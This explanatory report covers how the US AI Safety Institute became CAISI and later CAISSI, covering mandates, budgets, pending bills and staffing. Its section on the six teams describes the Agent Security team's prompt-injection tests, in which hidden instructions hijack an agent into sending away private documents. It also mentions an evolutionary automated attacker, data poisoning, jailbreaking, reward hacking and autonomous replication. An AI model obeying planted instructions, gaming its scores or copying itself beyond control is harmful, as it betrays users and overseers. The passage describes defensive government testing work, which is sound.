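# What CAISI kept from the US AI Safety Institute: staff, testing agreements, guidance and budget

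## What was the US AI Safety Institute, and what replaced it?

The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was a small office that tested advanced AI models for the US government. The Biden administration set it up in 2023–2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration recast the office as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) since about 30 September 2026. The office has stayed inside NIST under all three names.

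### A testing body inside a standards agency

NIST, founded in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, is the federal government's measurement laboratory. It calibrates instruments, sells reference materials of known composition and keeps official time. It also works with industry to write technical guidance on subjects such as cybersecurity. Companies follow this guidance because their customers ask for it or their contracts require it. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, describes the agency's approach to AI as voluntary and non-regulatory. NIST cannot license an AI model, fine its developer or stop its release.

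That makes NIST an odd home for a body that tests a possibly dangerous technology, but there were few alternatives. No law gave any federal agency the power to approve or refuse AI models, so President Biden had no regulator to give the job to. NIST had already published a voluntary guide to managing AI risks in January 2023. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a release from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie dates NIST's work on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) to the first Trump administration.

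The work also suited NIST because developing measurement methods is its job, and in 2023 there was no settled way to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Developers may also be more willing to share an unreleased model with an agency that cannot punish them for the results. However, they are also free to refuse, and a bad result does not oblige anyone to act.

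Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to have NIST write guidelines for testing AI systems, including by red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Two days later in London, as the United Kingdom opened its AI Safety Summit, Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US AI Safety Institute, which the order had not mentioned. Britain launched its own institute at the summit, and Japan followed in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) treats these three institutes as the first wave.

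The Commerce Department gave the new institute three jobs: to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to provide places where researchers could test for emerging risks. The institute later said it covered the full range of risks, including those to national security, public safety and individual rights. At first it had hardly any staff. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, an economic adviser in Biden's White House, started in February 2024.

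In January 2025, fourteen months after Harris's announcement, Kelly ran the institute and Elham Tabassi was its chief technology officer. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed voluntary testing agreements, under which developers give the government access to their models though no law requires it. The institute had published draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Its consortium of companies, universities and civil-society groups had more than 280 members in December 2024, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute also led a taskforce of federal agencies that tested models for national-security risks, and it had convened an international network of sister institutes.

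### Four changes in twenty months

Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. A follow-up order that month, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, directed officials to review all agency actions taken under Biden's order. The repeal ended the reporting duty for developers and removed the presidential instructions behind the institute's work. It did not abolish the institute, because Biden's order had not created it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that some tasks in Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in 2026, resemble those in Biden's order.

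The institute continued under its old name for four and a half months without a new mandate, until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it one on 3 June 2025. In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security and promised that innovators "will no longer be limited by these standards." This was an inaccurate description of the institute, which had never issued a regulation and had no power to do so. The two developers that let it test their models had agreed to the testing.

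The six tasks beneath that paragraph are much closer to what the institute had been doing. The center was to:

- write guidelines on the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign ones and the state of international competition;
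- look for security vulnerabilities in adversaries' systems, including backdoors (hidden ways to make a system misbehave), and for malign foreign influence;
- coordinate testing with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

The word "safety" appears in the statement only as part of the old name. A week later NIST (2025) told its outside advisory committee that the center would continue to operate within the agency.

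The White House added to the list on 23 July 2025 with its AI Action Plan, a policy program for the whole government. The center's staff speak of "seventeen taskings" from the plan. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, does contain seventeen recommended actions that name CAISI. One of them, on building and maintaining national-security evaluations, appears twice, so sixteen are distinct.

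The center's role in these actions varies widely. It leads three: evaluating frontier systems for national-security risks together with their developers, examining adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities and foreign influence, and testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also hosts meetings on evaluation for federal agencies and researchers at least twice a year. In most of the others it is one of several partners, for instance in a military research program on interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) or in setting standards for high-security data centers. In one action, agencies' security officers are asked only to consult the center, among others, when they respond to an incident. Another is about recruiting leading researchers at several agencies, including the center.

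The plan came with no money, and its actions are recommendations. *Ten Highlights of the White House’s AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised the section on national-security evaluations but warned that the plan's value would depend on the orders and agency decisions that followed it. Still, in that section the White House endorsed the institute's premise that the most powerful systems may soon pose new risks in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and it put the center in charge of evaluating those risks.

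The latest change came on 29 September 2026, when Trump signed an order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI", except in existing rules, contracts and grants (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Earlier that month, he had told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his social media followers, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026).

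NIST complied within a day. It last updated *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the center's new name, on 30 September. The same afternoon, it modified its general page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017). Some accounts put the renaming in October, which is too late. It is safe to infer that the order was the reason for the renaming, because the dates fit and the careers page echoes the order's language about a new era of Super Intelligence.

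The order behind the new name defines superintelligence (SI) far more broadly than AI developers, who usually mean a hypothetical intellect that surpasses the best human minds. Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that SI covers whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence, which is any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals that people set. This definition includes spam filters. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, but the order itself did not change the center's field.

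The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's June 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" and "NIST staff" in place of a named NIST laboratory. The mandate has passed to a new body only once, in 2025, so the relevant comparison is between the institute and the center under either of its names.

### What changed between the two mandates

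| | The institute, 2023–January 2025 | The center, since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks in scope | National security, public safety, individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons |
| American models | Tests under voluntary agreements | Tests under voluntary agreements |
| Foreign models | No separate task | Capabilities, adoption, backdoors, foreign influence; censorship in Chinese models |
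| Guidance | Safety, security and testing | Security and evaluation; help with voluntary standards |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | No task |
| Industry | A consortium for joint research | The same, plus the role of industry's main contact point in government |
| Other agencies | Joint national-security testing | Joint testing, plus many shared tasks under the Action Plan |
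| Abroad | A network of sister institutes | Resistance to foreign regulation; US dominance of AI standards |
| Power to compel developers | None | None |

The largest cuts are in the first row. Public safety and individual rights are gone, which leaves the center without a clear basis for studying, for example, a model that discriminates between job applicants or gives dangerous advice to a distressed user. The word "demonstrable" narrows the scope further, at least on paper, because much of the worry about frontier models in 2023 concerned dangers that nobody could yet demonstrate, such as a model escaping its operators' control. The Action Plan slightly widened the scope again by giving the center a part in research on interpretability and methods of controlling AI systems. Nearly all the additions concern other countries, especially China.

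Observers disagreed about whether the institute's purpose had changed along with its name. Carvao (2025), writing a month after Lutnick's statement, called the new name "a mark of a deeper change in national priorities". He thought the government had moved between two competing visions of AI governance, from one concerned with long-term risk and public accountability to one concerned with innovation, speed and global competitiveness. In the statement that MacKenzie published, Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the recasting a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and pointed to the center's work on model evaluation and security vulnerabilities.

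Carson was also lobbying. His next sentence asked lawmakers to give the center enough resources and authority, and he had good reason to call the center the new administration's own idea, since he wanted the administration to keep it. But the text supported him. Testing, voluntary agreements and work with other agencies all carried over into the six tasks, and three weeks after Carvao wrote, the Action Plan made the center the lead evaluator of American frontier models for national-security risks. The careers page of September 2026 still lists pre-deployment evaluations, which test a model before its developer releases it, as part of one team's work.

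Carvao's reading is more convincing on the purpose of the testing. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: the spread of AI through the American economy, an international environment that favors American AI, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and its protection from adversaries. Testing a new American model for dangerous capabilities could fit under "secure deployment", but the list gives little sign that the office began as a safety institute. The center kept most of the institute's tools but gives a different account of why the government needs them.

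### What capacity means

Capacity here means the center's ability to carry out its tasks, which is separate from whether it has been assigned them. Carrying them out requires five things.

- **Skilled people.** Someone has to build an automated test of a model's hacking ability, and someone with laboratory experience has to judge whether its answers would really help a person make a pathogen. Few people can do either, and AI companies want them too.
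- **Access to models.** Testers learn most when they get a model before its release and with some of the developer's safeguards off, since a refusal can hide what the model is able to do.
- **Test methods.** These wear out. Once every new model passes a test, it no longer tells them apart, so a method from 2024 may be of little use in 2026 unless someone has kept rebuilding it.
- **Money.** For a federal office this means above all an appropriation, money that Congress provides for a stated purpose, usually for one fiscal year. Without one, the office depends on what its parent agency can spare.
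- **Someone who receives and uses the results.** That may be a developer who repairs a flaw before release, or an official who can act on a warning.

An office can lose any one of these and keep the rest. Without biologists, it cannot interpret a test of biological knowledge, even if it has full access. If nobody reads its reports, they have no effect, however good the tests are. A change of name does not count as a loss if the office still runs the same tests, and a task listed on a web page counts as capacity only if somebody is doing it.

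## How much money and legal backing does the center have?

No law establishes the center. Congress allows it up to $10 million a year. With a loan, it could spend about $15 million in FY2026. President Trump asked for $28 million for FY2027, which began on 1 October 2026, but Congress had not settled the amount by early December.

### Four years of budgets

| Fiscal year | Requested for the center | What Congress provided | What the center could spend |
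|---|---|---|---|
| FY2024 | Nothing; the institute did not exist when the budget went to Congress | Up to $10 million | Up to $10 million |
| FY2025 | — | No separate amount | About $5 million from a loan, plus a share of NIST's research budget |
| FY2026 | — | Up to $10 million | About $15 million, including the loan |
| FY2027 | $28 million | Not settled; a House committee proposed up to $15 million | Stopgap funding until 11 December 2026 |

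Congress first capped the institute's funding at $10 million in the spending agreement it passed in March 2024, a few months after Harris announced the institute. The cap for FY2026 was the same.

Published accounts put the center's current budget at $10 million, $11 million or $15 million because they count different things. The $10 million is the FY2026 appropriation. Federal Budget IQ quotes the explanatory statement that accompanied the law. An Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), uses the same figure.

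The $15 million figure comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP adds the center's appropriation to half of a $10 million loan that covers FY2025 and FY2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal agencies' technology. It was made before the institute was recast as CAISI, so the center inherited the money. The loan had the narrower purpose of evaluating models for dangerous capabilities and helping federal agencies adopt AI safely.

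The $11 million is NIST's starting point for the FY2027 request. In *NIST Budget Update*, two NIST officials, Gates and Szakal (2026), presented a proposal to raise the center's budget "from $11.0 M to $28.0 M". They did not explain the extra million in the base, but it most likely reflects the usual adjustment for pay rises and other growing costs. IFP gives the request as $27 million, with the same base and a slightly smaller increase, but NIST's own figure is safer to use.

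Discussions of the center's funding also cite a larger figure, $55 million, but most of that money is for other parts of NIST. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited it in a letter to House appropriators that 25 other organizations signed. In FY2026 Congress directed NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI and "up to" $10 million of that through the center, so the center has a maximum but no guaranteed minimum. The other $45 million pays for AI research and measurement science elsewhere in the agency.

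### What $10 million buys

IFP's cost model can convert these sums into staff numbers and computing budgets. It starts with a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington in 2025, and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and the cost of running the agency, which gives about $350,000 per person. It adds 10% for other overheads, then adds 10% of that subtotal for contracts and grants and 8% of it for computing.

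Each dollar of staff costs therefore requires about $1.30 of budget (1.1 × 1.18). A budget of $10 million leaves $7.7 million for staff, enough for 22 people. IFP assumes one support worker for every six to ten technical staff, so 19 or 20 of the 22 would be technical. Lutnick listed six tasks for the center, so there would be about three technical staff for each.

About $680,000 goes to computing, which would rent 26 high-end AI chips all year at an assumed price of $3 an hour each. The center would need these chips mostly for models whose weights it can download, including many Chinese ones, since a closed model usually runs on its developer's machines.

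The same assumptions give these results for larger budgets:

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | FY2026 appropriation | 22 | $0.7 million |
| $15 million | FY2026 spending with the loan | 33 | $1.0 million |
| $28 million | FY2027 request | 62 | $1.9 million |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the Action Plan tasks | 185 | $5.7 million |

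These figures illustrate scale and are not counts of the center's actual staff. The model uses the same cost for every employee, which overstates the cost of administrators and understates the cost of senior researchers. A center that spent more on computing would have to employ fewer people.

According to the Associated Press, the center's $10 million is about one-eighth of the UK institute's annual budget, which implies a UK budget of roughly $80 million. If the loan is counted as part of the center's funding, the UK institute had about five times as much as the center in FY2026.

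IFP calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match the UK institute's share of total government spending. This is hard to reconcile with the Associated Press figure, which implies a proportional American budget closer to $320 million, since the US federal budget is roughly four times the British one. Even without adjusting for size, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, spends much less on its testing body than Britain does.

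### The fight over FY2027

The administration's request would more than double the center's budget. The money would pay for testing commercial systems for cybersecurity, chemical and biological threats, analyzing leading Chinese models, and assessing how fast AI is progressing. The same request would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programs by 14%, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million.

The House committee was less generous to the center and proposed a similarly low $725.4 million for the laboratories. In its report on the bill (House Appropriations Committee, 2026), it allowed the center "up to $15,000,000" and directed NIST to fund a new grant program from that sum, for research on the security of AI chips and on ways to verify where the chips are. The committee approved the bill 32 to 28 on 13 May 2026, according to AERA's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY 2027 CJS Bill Affecting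 NSF* (2026).

The House bill would give the center about $15 million, the same total it had in FY2026. That is 50% more than the FY2026 appropriation, but the center also had the loan that year, which covered only FY2025 and FY2026. Under the House bill, the center would have to pay for the chip grants out of its total, leaving less for testing. The committee also gave NIST 180 days to produce both a framework for securing AI systems and guidance on the risks of open-source models. It named the center in connection with the framework.

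The Senate Appropriations Committee published its draft bill on 12 November, six weeks into the fiscal year. The committee's summary of the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST but gives no separate figure for the center. In *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, published by the Stand Up for Science Foundation, Irene Ngun found that the Senate amounts for most civilian research stayed close to FY2026 levels. She noted on 19 November that funding levels were still under negotiation and that the current stopgap law would expire on 11 December.

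Such a law normally lets agencies keep spending at the previous year's rate. The center would probably have about $10 million a year, a third less than it could spend in FY2026, unless NIST has found money to replace the loan.

IFP lists several ways the administration could find money for the center. NIST's leaders have discretion over about 70% of the agency's main research account, and the Commerce Department has a fund for one-time expenses that typically provides tens of millions of dollars a year. Other agencies could pay the center for evaluations or lend it staff. However, moving research money to the center might conflict with Congress's instructions, which give its funding as "up to" a set amount, and IFP thinks the smaller measures would not be enough for even a minimal center. IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a nonprofit foundation through which companies and philanthropies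 could support NIST's work.

### A center without a statute

Neither founding the institute nor turning it into CAISI required a vote in Congress. The center therefore "lacks a formal authorization", in the words of FedScoop, a federal technology news site.

A commerce secretary could therefore close the center, merge it into another NIST office or give it a different mission without asking Congress. The executive branch has already changed its name twice. No law protects the center as a separate office with its own director and duties. NIST's broader work on AI standards is more secure because it has its own section in the law that governs the agency.

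Yearly appropriations also make planning difficult. The $10 million ceiling applies to a single fiscal year, and the center can go months into the next one without knowing its budget. That makes it harder to recruit a researcher who would have to leave a company job, or to build a test that takes two years to develop.

A statute would solve only part of this problem. Congress normally funds an office in two steps. An authorization establishes the office and recommends or permits a level of spending, and an appropriation provides the money. A law that authorized $100 million a year would not itself give the center any money, but it would make the center harder to abolish and give its supporters a figure to cite when appropriators write their bills.

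### The bills to establish it

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has led the effort in the House. MeriTalk reported that the idea builds on recommendations from a bipartisan AI task force he co-led in the previous Congress. Obernolte estimates that the center needs close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's coverage page, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told lawmakers that the center would benefit from more resources.

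Obernolte has put forward two versions. The first, the Great American AI Act, is a broad draft he released in June 2026 with Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would authorize $100 million a year for the center from FY2027 to FY2029. It would also block many state AI laws for three years, according to *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026).

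This draft would make the center much more powerful by requiring developers to report accidents to it and submit to audits by private organizations it licenses, with penalties of $1 million per violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes industry objections to the audits and to the data developers would have to share. The center's legal status is thus tied to two larger disputes, over state laws and mandatory oversight.

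The second version, H.R. 9363, leaves those disputes out. Obernolte introduced it on 18 June 2026 with supporters from both parties, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously a week later. It would rename the office yet again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), the text drafted two days before the bill's introduction, includes these provisions:

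- The center would get an authorization of $20 million a year from FY2027 to FY2032, although the section establishing it would expire five years after enactment.
- It would evaluate American and foreign frontier systems, and developers would take part through voluntary agreements.
- The commerce secretary could hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal pay rules, at salaries up to the vice president's.
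- The director would have a place in White House discussions of AI policy and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council.
- No government could use the information that developers share with the center to regulate the activities it concerns, and the center itself would have no power to make or enforce rules.

The bill would mostly put existing practice into law. The main practical gain is the hiring authority, because ordinary federal salaries make it hard to compete for researchers. The direct line to the National Security Council would also get the center's findings to officials who can act on them.

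Under IFP's assumptions, $20 million would support about 44 people. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the duties in his own bill. He offered one amendment to raise it to $100 million, enough for about 220 people, and another to remove the cap of 15 experts, but withdrew both.

Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) explains the retreat. Committee chairman Brian Babin favored a higher amount but wanted to authorize the center "in a manner that does not undermine future progress on the bill". Obernolte accepted that nobody yet knew how much the center needed and expected a better estimate before the full House voted.

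In the Senate, Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, have their own bill, S. 3952, which would write the center into law and direct it to develop voluntary testing standards. Cantwell went further in a framework she published on October 7. Under it, NIST would set safety standards for frontier models, the government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers complied. An aide told Roll Call that penalties could be civil or criminal, depending on the violation (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

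Cantwell's framework has no legislative text. Majority Leader John Thune was working on a separate AI bill without her, and Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, favored a role for "independent judges" and a federal standard to deal with differing state laws. Support for a permanent center is broad in both parties, but none of these proposals has yet established it in statute, and senators disagree about whether it should remain a voluntary testing body or become part of a regulatory system.

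### Is more money justified?

IFP bases its case for a much larger budget on events in the spring of 2026. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5, models much better able to carry out cyberattacks on their own, the White House had to assemble a task force in a hurry. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos. IFP argues that a well-funded center could have given officials more warning. That is plausible, though the center's budget does not explain why another agency lacked access to Mythos.

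IFP describes two possible budgets for the center. A "limited" center at $26 million a year could run basic evaluations of new American and foreign models and write baseline standards, but it would have little capacity for work with industry, foreign partners or the intelligence agencies. An "equipped" center at $84 million could carry out every task in the Action Plan that IFP counts as part of readiness for advanced AI. The center's FY2026 budget was well below $26 million, and the president's request would slightly exceed that amount.

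One of IFP's assumptions probably makes these estimates too low. IFP expects evaluations to run for many years before they need major updates, freeing their developers for other work. Tests of AI models have tended to become outdated much faster than that, so the center would need more engineers for longer.

There are also reasons to be cautious about a sudden jump to $84 million or $100 million. On IFP's figures, $84 million would mean growing from about 22 people to 185, in a field where qualified applicants are scarce and at an office that has no permanent director. Some of the work could also be done elsewhere. IFP acknowledges that companies are already good at testing general capabilities and that outside researchers can do much of the work on backdoors and resistance to attack. A larger center could also mean less money for the rest of NIST, whose laboratories face cuts in both the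 president's request and the House bill.

These objections are much weaker against $28 million. The administration itself requested that amount, which is close to the cost of the smallest center IFP thinks could do the job. The request also came before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

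## Which staff stayed, and who does the work now?

Most of the institute's staff kept their jobs when the Trump administration dismissed recent hires across the government in early 2025. It is much harder to say how many are still there in December 2026, because the center's careers page gives no headcount and press reports mention later departures without counting them. According to the careers page, six small teams do the work, and none of them was hiring when NIST last updated the page on 30 September 2026.

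### How many people work there

The office has always been small. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich (2025), a political philosopher on loan from Stanford University, recalled being roughly its fifth employee when he arrived in April 2024. That summer, while the institute was hiring, he attended a staff retreat of 20 to 25 people. The team grew during the year, so it probably ended 2024 near the top of that range or slightly above it. This estimate relies on Reich's memory of the retreat, but no firmer figure for 2024 has been found.

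The only evidence of staffing levels in the months after the dismissals is Reich's remark in March 2025 that the "vast majority" of the people hired under Biden still worked there. If the institute started the year with about 25 people and lost a few, it would have had a little over 20.

The evidence on staff numbers in 2026 is indirect. Transformer's mid-2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the UK institute had more than three times as many staff as the center. Under the Institute for Progress's cost assumptions, the center could afford 22 people, or 33 with the loan, though it may have employed fewer. These figures suggest the center is about as large as the US institute was in 2024, or somewhat larger, with a much longer list of tasks.

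### The dismissals of early 2025

New federal employees serve a probationary period, typically a year, during which an agency can dismiss them much more easily than established civil servants. Being on probation does not imply wrongdoing. Employees who change agencies, and some who are promoted into management, also serve a probationary period.

A policy of dismissing probationary employees could empty the institute because it was so new, though the same policy would barely affect an older laboratory. The institute's first technical hires had started in April 2024, so in February 2025 even they had worked there for less than a year. Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, observed in Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* that virtually all of its staff were on probation.

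On Trump's first day back in office, the government's personnel agency suggested that other agencies consider dismissing such employees. A month later, on 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to cut 497 people, about one in seven of its staff. The list included 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half of the staff running the CHIPS program, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing in the United States. Axios concluded that the institute was "gutted", but Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) reported that officials had not yet settled how many employees would go, though some had received verbal notice.

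Most commentators wrote as if the matter were decided. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, thought the cuts might end the institute. He quoted Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, on the loss of the country's "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, expected lasting damage to the government's expertise. He also wrongly described the 497 as AI experts, when many of them worked on semiconductors.

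On 3 March, the Commerce Department dismissed 73 probationary employees at NIST, about 15% of the number planned. Of these, 42 worked in the CHIPS offices, and Axios (2025) reported that none were technical staff. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) gave the same totals. Neither outlet identified the offices of the other 31, so a few administrators at the institute could have been among them. But Ball wrote that week that the threat to the institute "did not come to fruition", and Reich, speaking on 11 March, knew of no cuts there. Reich had left in January and was relying on what he heard from outside, but he had worked with the institute's staff for nine months, and his account agrees with Ball's.

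Why the plan shrank is unclear. Days before the dismissals, a federal court in California ruled that the personnel agency had no authority to order other agencies to fire people, which left the decision with the Commerce Department. But the ruling did not name the department, and one dismissed employee complained that NIST seemed to think the ruling did not apply to the agency. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may also have wanted to keep the AI staff. At his confirmation hearing in January, he praised NIST's scientists for understanding the technology and called the agency an "essential hub of knowledge".

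The February forecasts were therefore wrong about the institute, though the plan they described did exist. Axios (2025) had asked whether the administration was singling out the institute for its work on safety or dismissing whoever was easiest to dismiss. The outcome counts against the first explanation, because the administration had an easy way to remove these staff and did not use it.

### Who left and who stayed

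The accounts from early 2025 name no institute staff who were dismissed, and the departures they mention were voluntary. Elizabeth Kelly, the director, left in February. Reich left in January, partly because he was unsure what would happen to the institute and partly because he wanted the rest of his sabbatical for other projects. He knew of "a few other people" who had also chosen to go. The accounts do not count buyouts separately, so the voluntary departures could include people who took them.

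There is little on record about staffing after March 2025. An Associated Press story on ABC News in November 2026 reported that the center "has experienced departures" but not how many or from which teams. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials were to move, but did not name them.

Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI, is the best-documented example of someone who stayed. He joined the institute in April 2024, and Transformer still listed him as the center's head of AI safety in mid-2026, a year after the institute became CAISI. He has since left. The same Transformer article said the center had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Kelly made a similar claim about the institute when she resigned, but she was praising her own team.

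The center has also continued some of the institute's work. In March 2026, NIST officials told the agency's outside advisers that the center's current program included tests the institute had published in January 2025. This suggests that the center kept enough people who understood the tests to go on developing them, though it is weaker evidence than a list of names would be, because a team can inherit software from people who have left.

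### The six teams

NIST describes the center as a research unit that reports directly to the agency's director and "acts as a startup within government". Its staff work in these teams:

| Team | Main work | Connection with the institute's work |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Security | Attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses; writes security guidance | Continues tests published in January 2025 |
| Applied Systems | Measures how AI performs in real workplaces; checks whether tests are sound | Sounder testing was already a goal; workplace studies are a newer emphasis |
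| Chem/Bio | Tests chemical and biological capabilities | Continues one of the institute's main subjects |
| Cyber | Tests the ability to find and exploit software flaws | Continues one of the institute's main subjects |
| Frontier Assessment | Tracks American and foreign models; works with developers on pre-deployment evaluations | Pre-deployment work continues; the foreign comparisons date from the 2025 mandate |
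| Partnerships | Manages agreements; writes guidelines; deals with standards bodies | Continues work on agreements and guidance |

The Agent Security team can be traced most clearly to the institute. An AI agent is a system that acts for its user, for example by reading email and editing files. An attacker can hijack it by hiding instructions in something it reads, so that it sends away private documents instead of summarizing them. To study this, the staff built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They can then plant an attack and check whether it hijacks the agent.

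They have since added an automated attacker that uses evolutionary search. It tries many attacks, keeps the ones that work best and produces variations on them. The staff measure how much searching it takes to break each model. A fixed list of attacks tends to make a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker who fails will try something else. The team also studies data poisoning (corrupting the material a model learns from), jailbreaking (using prompts to get a model to bypass its safeguards) and reward hacking (a system getting a good score without doing the task properly).

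The Cyber and Chem/Bio teams cover the dangers that most concerned the institute. The Cyber team tests whether a model can find a flaw in software, write code that exploits it and automate the steps of an attack. Some of these tests run automatically, and in others a human expert works with the model. The Chem/Bio team deals with both general chatbots and specialized systems that predict or design biological molecules. The two kinds of system require different skills, so the center has looked for structural biologists as well as software engineers.

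Frontier Assessment has the widest range of work. It evaluates new models, writes briefings for officials, and builds the computing infrastructure for running many tests quickly. It is also working on ways to give models credit for partial progress. If a cyberattack takes ten steps and a model completes nine, a pass-or-fail test records a zero, and officials get no warning that the next model may succeed. Another project compares what different models cost to run for the same result.

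Applied Systems does the work furthest from the institute's original concerns. Its "uplift studies" measure how much more productive AI makes people, and its field tests show which systems users prefer in their ordinary work. Both fit the current administration's interest in spreading AI through the economy. But the team also checks whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to and whether good scores predict good performance in use. Reich described replacing improvised red-teaming with tests that others could repeat as one of the institute's central aims.

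Reich listed nuclear weapons and autonomous replication, meaning a model's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help, among the risks that testing was meant to cover in 2024. NIST's descriptions of the six teams mention neither. Nuclear questions may go to a testing taskforce that the center leads, since its members include the Energy Department, which has the nuclear expertise. Autonomous replication could fall under Frontier Assessment's work on general capabilities, but NIST does not say so.

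If the center has between 22 and 33 people, its teams average four to six members, counting managers and support staff. Teams that small would need to work together, and according to NIST they commonly do. One resignation could remove most of a team's knowledge of a subject.

### From recruitment to a standstill

On 19 December 2025, the center tried to expand by publishing a call for experts, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Applicants could seek a federal job, a stay as a guest researcher or a collaboration through a nonprofit. The call asked for engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity experts, biologists and specialists in measurement. Some of the trade press covered it only later. *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* (Smith, 2026) appeared in March, which may explain why the call is sometimes mistaken for a 2026 initiative.

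The center advertised vacancies separately from the form, which was not a job application. Applied Systems was looking for a research scientist in December. According to federal notices reposted on FreshGovJobs, the Cyber team was also hiring, and the center wanted someone to run biology evaluations. On USAJOBS, the government's recruitment site, the center advertised for engineers and scientists for Agent Security and a technical staff member for Frontier Assessment. So at least five of the six teams, all but Partnerships, advertised jobs under the CAISI name.

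Several of the notices invoked direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint qualified people without the usual competitive ranking of applicants. NIST justified this by citing a "severe shortage of candidates". In March 2026, its officials were still asking their outside advisers how the agency could recruit AI researchers faster. The number of people the center hired through these notices is not public.

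By the end of September, NIST had marked all six teams as "not hiring at this time". The only opening it mentioned was a research fellowship program, run through the National Academies, in which Applied Systems takes part twice a year. The update coincided with the center's change of name, so it does not show when recruitment stopped. NIST gave no reason, but money is a likely one. The fiscal year and the period covered by the loan both ended on September 30, and it would have been risky to hire permanent staff before Congress settled the center's budget.

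### Why recruitment is difficult

Even when the center has vacancies, it must compete for staff with AI companies that can pay far more. NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed the salary for the Applied Systems post as $120,579 to $195,200. The upper figure is the ordinary federal ceiling, and the Institute for Progress thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more. Agencies can exceed the ceiling through special categories for senior scientists and some posts outside the normal civil service. Direct-hire authority speeds up appointments but does not raise pay. The special hiring authority in Obernolte's bill would address the pay problem.

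The shortage extends beyond the center. Frazier noted that the Biden White House had counted only 250 hires of AI practitioners by October 2024, during a government-wide recruitment drive. At the institute's 2024 retreat, Reich recalled, one speaker thanked everyone for turning down better-paid jobs in industry. Reich objected that working for a democratic government on such an important technology was hardly a sacrifice. Some people will accept lower pay for that reason, but they are a small group to recruit from.

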